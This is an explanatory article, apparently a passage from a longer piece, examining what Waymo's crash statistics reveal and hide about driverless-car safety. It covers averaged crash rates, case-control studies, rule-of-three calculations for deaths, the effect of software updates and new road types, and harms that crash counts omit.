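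These results may not apply to other companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate, but Cruise's was much higher. For current fleets, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

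### How a good average can hide a weakness

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because their crash rate is so low. Its examples are a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and another driver running a red light. The argument works for hazards like these, because the fleet meets them regularly and they often cause injuries, but not for situations that are rare or seldom end in a collision.

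Suppose that 99.9% of driving is ordinary and 0.1% involves an unusual situation. In ordinary driving, people have 3 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.5. In unusual situations, people have 6 and the fleet has 30. The fleet's overall rate is

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 30 ≈ 0.53,

compared with about 3.0 for people. With these invented numbers, the fleet is 82% safer on average, yet five times as dangerous as people in the situations it doesn't understand.

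Many of the known cases in which Waymo's cars misread a scene injured nobody, so they don't raise the injury rate. The company reported no collisions from the school bus fault that led to its 2025 recall, or from its cars entering closed lanes in October and November 2026. Even if 50 such mistakes had each caused an injury crash by June 2026, its cars would have had about 230 injury crashes instead of 180, still 77% fewer than the human benchmark. We can therefore learn very little from the average injury rate about how well the cars understand unusual scenes.

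A fleet that misreads some road closures can still prevent hundreds of injuries by monitoring junctions carefully. For someone choosing between Waymo and an average human driver for an ordinary city ride, the overall crash rate matters more than the strange failures.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known study to compare particular situations is now mainly of historical interest. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 crashes involving automated cars in California with five crashes involving human-driven cars at the same or similar locations, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day.

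Compared with the crashes of human-driven cars, those of automated cars had 5.25 times the odds of happening at dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.6 to 10.8) and 1.99 times the odds of happening during a turn (1.4 to 2.8). They were less likely to happen in rain or while the car was going straight. The researchers suggest that changing light might interfere with the sensors, and that automated cars lack awareness of their surroundings in complex turns.

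News reports and even the study's abstract present these numbers as a higher risk of crashing. But the study compares crashes with other crashes and doesn't measure how far either group drove. Suppose people have 100 crashes per million miles, 10 of them while turning, and an automated fleet has 20, of which 4 happen while turning. The odds ratio for turning is

(4/16) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25,

although the fleet crashes while turning 60% less often per mile. Turning crashes simply fell by less than the others.

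The data have other limits. The crashes date from 2023 or earlier and include test cars with a person at the wheel. When an automated car ran into the back of another vehicle, a person was driving it 72% of the time. The dawn and dusk result is especially uncertain. Before matching, only 3.5% of crashes in the automated group, which also included cars with driver assistance, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human crashes. Because the researchers matched crashes by time of day, the light was probably similar in most matched sets, and the high ratio may depend on a few exceptions.

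Abdel-Aty and Ding's figures also imply that roughly 1.4% of crashes involving cars with an ADS happened in work zones or near earlier incidents, almost the same as the 1.3% for human drivers. The share for the whole automated group was about 5%, but that group included cars with driver assistance, whose share was about 7.5 percentage points higher than that of ADS cars. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show that unusual situations cause more trouble for ADS cars than for people.

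Newer work suggests the opposite about turning. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. If the overall driverless crash rate was 32% of the human rate, as in the IIHS study, the rate for this type would be about 7% to 15% of the human rate. This is a rough estimate because Jang's data include Cruise, while the IIHS rate covers only Waymo. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes, and its classifications agreed with other entries in the reports only 74% of the time.

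Jang says the two turning results aren't directly comparable, partly because Abdel-Aty and Ding grouped all turns together. Neither Jang nor Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate for dawn and dusk. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

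Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. Suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average. Its chance of driving *M* miles without one is e^(−*rM*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*rM*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*M*.

US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the statistical rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower death rate.

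Waymo has now driven further than that, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was killed by another car. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to include the crash because the human figures also include drivers who weren't at fault. Counting one death raises the upper limit from 3/*M* to about 4.7/*M*, and the distance needed to about 395 million miles.

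The figure of 1.2 is an imperfect benchmark because it counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on such streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, Waymo would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 285 million with two. Its 271 million miles would be enough if its vehicles had been in one fatal crash, but not two. The article's count begins in June 2025, so it may not include every fatal crash. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a difference in deaths.

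The absence of fatal crashes in the IIHS study is therefore weak evidence that self-driving cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have had none about a third of the time.

A small improvement is much harder to demonstrate. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below 1.2 per 100 million miles would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to show that its rate was lower. Companies therefore also use simulation. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations covered only the kinds of fatal crash that people have,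 and a driverless car could cause different ones.

### When the software or the roads change

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same throughout the *M* miles. A software update can change the rate. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, changed how its cars behaved around school buses. Miles driven before an update are still relevant, because most of the software probably stays the same, but they are weaker evidence about the current rate than miles driven after it.

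A release used for six weeks at four million miles a week has covered 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious rise in the fleet's injury rate would soon be visible. But six weeks without a death would only show that the release's death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is about ten times the human rate.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would make each result less certain. It notes that researchers also combine different makers' versions when they study safety features such as automatic braking, and says it evaluates each new release before using it. Comparing two editions of its figures gives a rough idea of recent performance. The edition for December 2025 implies about 120 injury crashes over 170.7 million miles. The next 100 million miles or so added about 60, a slightly lower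 rate, though the comparison isn't exact because the later edition also adds Atlanta. The figures show no sign that the average got worse in the first half of 2026, even though that period included the San Antonio flood and the first closed-lane entries.

New types of road are a bigger problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars haven't driven far enough on freeways to support one there. A good record at city junctions is weak evidence about merging at 65 mph. Insurers face the same difficulty when a fleet moves to new conditions, which is the subject of *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)*.

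One simple way to think about it is to count each old mile as a fraction *w* of a new one:

useful miles = new miles + *w* × old miles.

If *w* is 0.1, Waymo's 271 million miles count as only about 27 million miles on the new roads. Nobody knows *w* in advance, because it depends on how well the system's abilities transfer to those roads.

### What crash rates leave out

An injury rate doesn't include the time people lose when a car blocks the road. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco power outage doesn't count as a crash, regardless of what happened to the patient. Near misses don't count either, so a car that drives past a school bus while a child is crossing affects the crash rate only if it hits someone.

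Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. For example, if a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits someone else, the crash doesn't count, but it would if the driver hit the robotaxi. Waymo excludes crashes without contact because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison with people fair, but the injury rate leaves out some of the harm that both kinds of driver cause.

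The crash rate also reflects the help that cars get from remote assistants. This doesn't make the figures misleading, because passengers care about the result however the company achieves it. But a low crash rate isn't evidence that the cars would do as well without help, or that the service would stay as safe if hundreds of cars needed help at once.

Finally, Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars also stay off the road in some storms, while the human figures are annual averages that include people who had to drive through them. Avoiding storms may not affect the comparison much in Waymo's current cities, since only 5% of human drivers' crashes and 3% of Waymo's in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. It would matter much more in a city with snowy winters.

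Crash rates also can't replace the missing counts of how many stopped school buses or closed lanes the cars handled correctly. Waymo could probably estimate these from its cars' recordings. Comparable figures for human drivers would be harder to get, but cameras on school buses and at roadworks could supply some.
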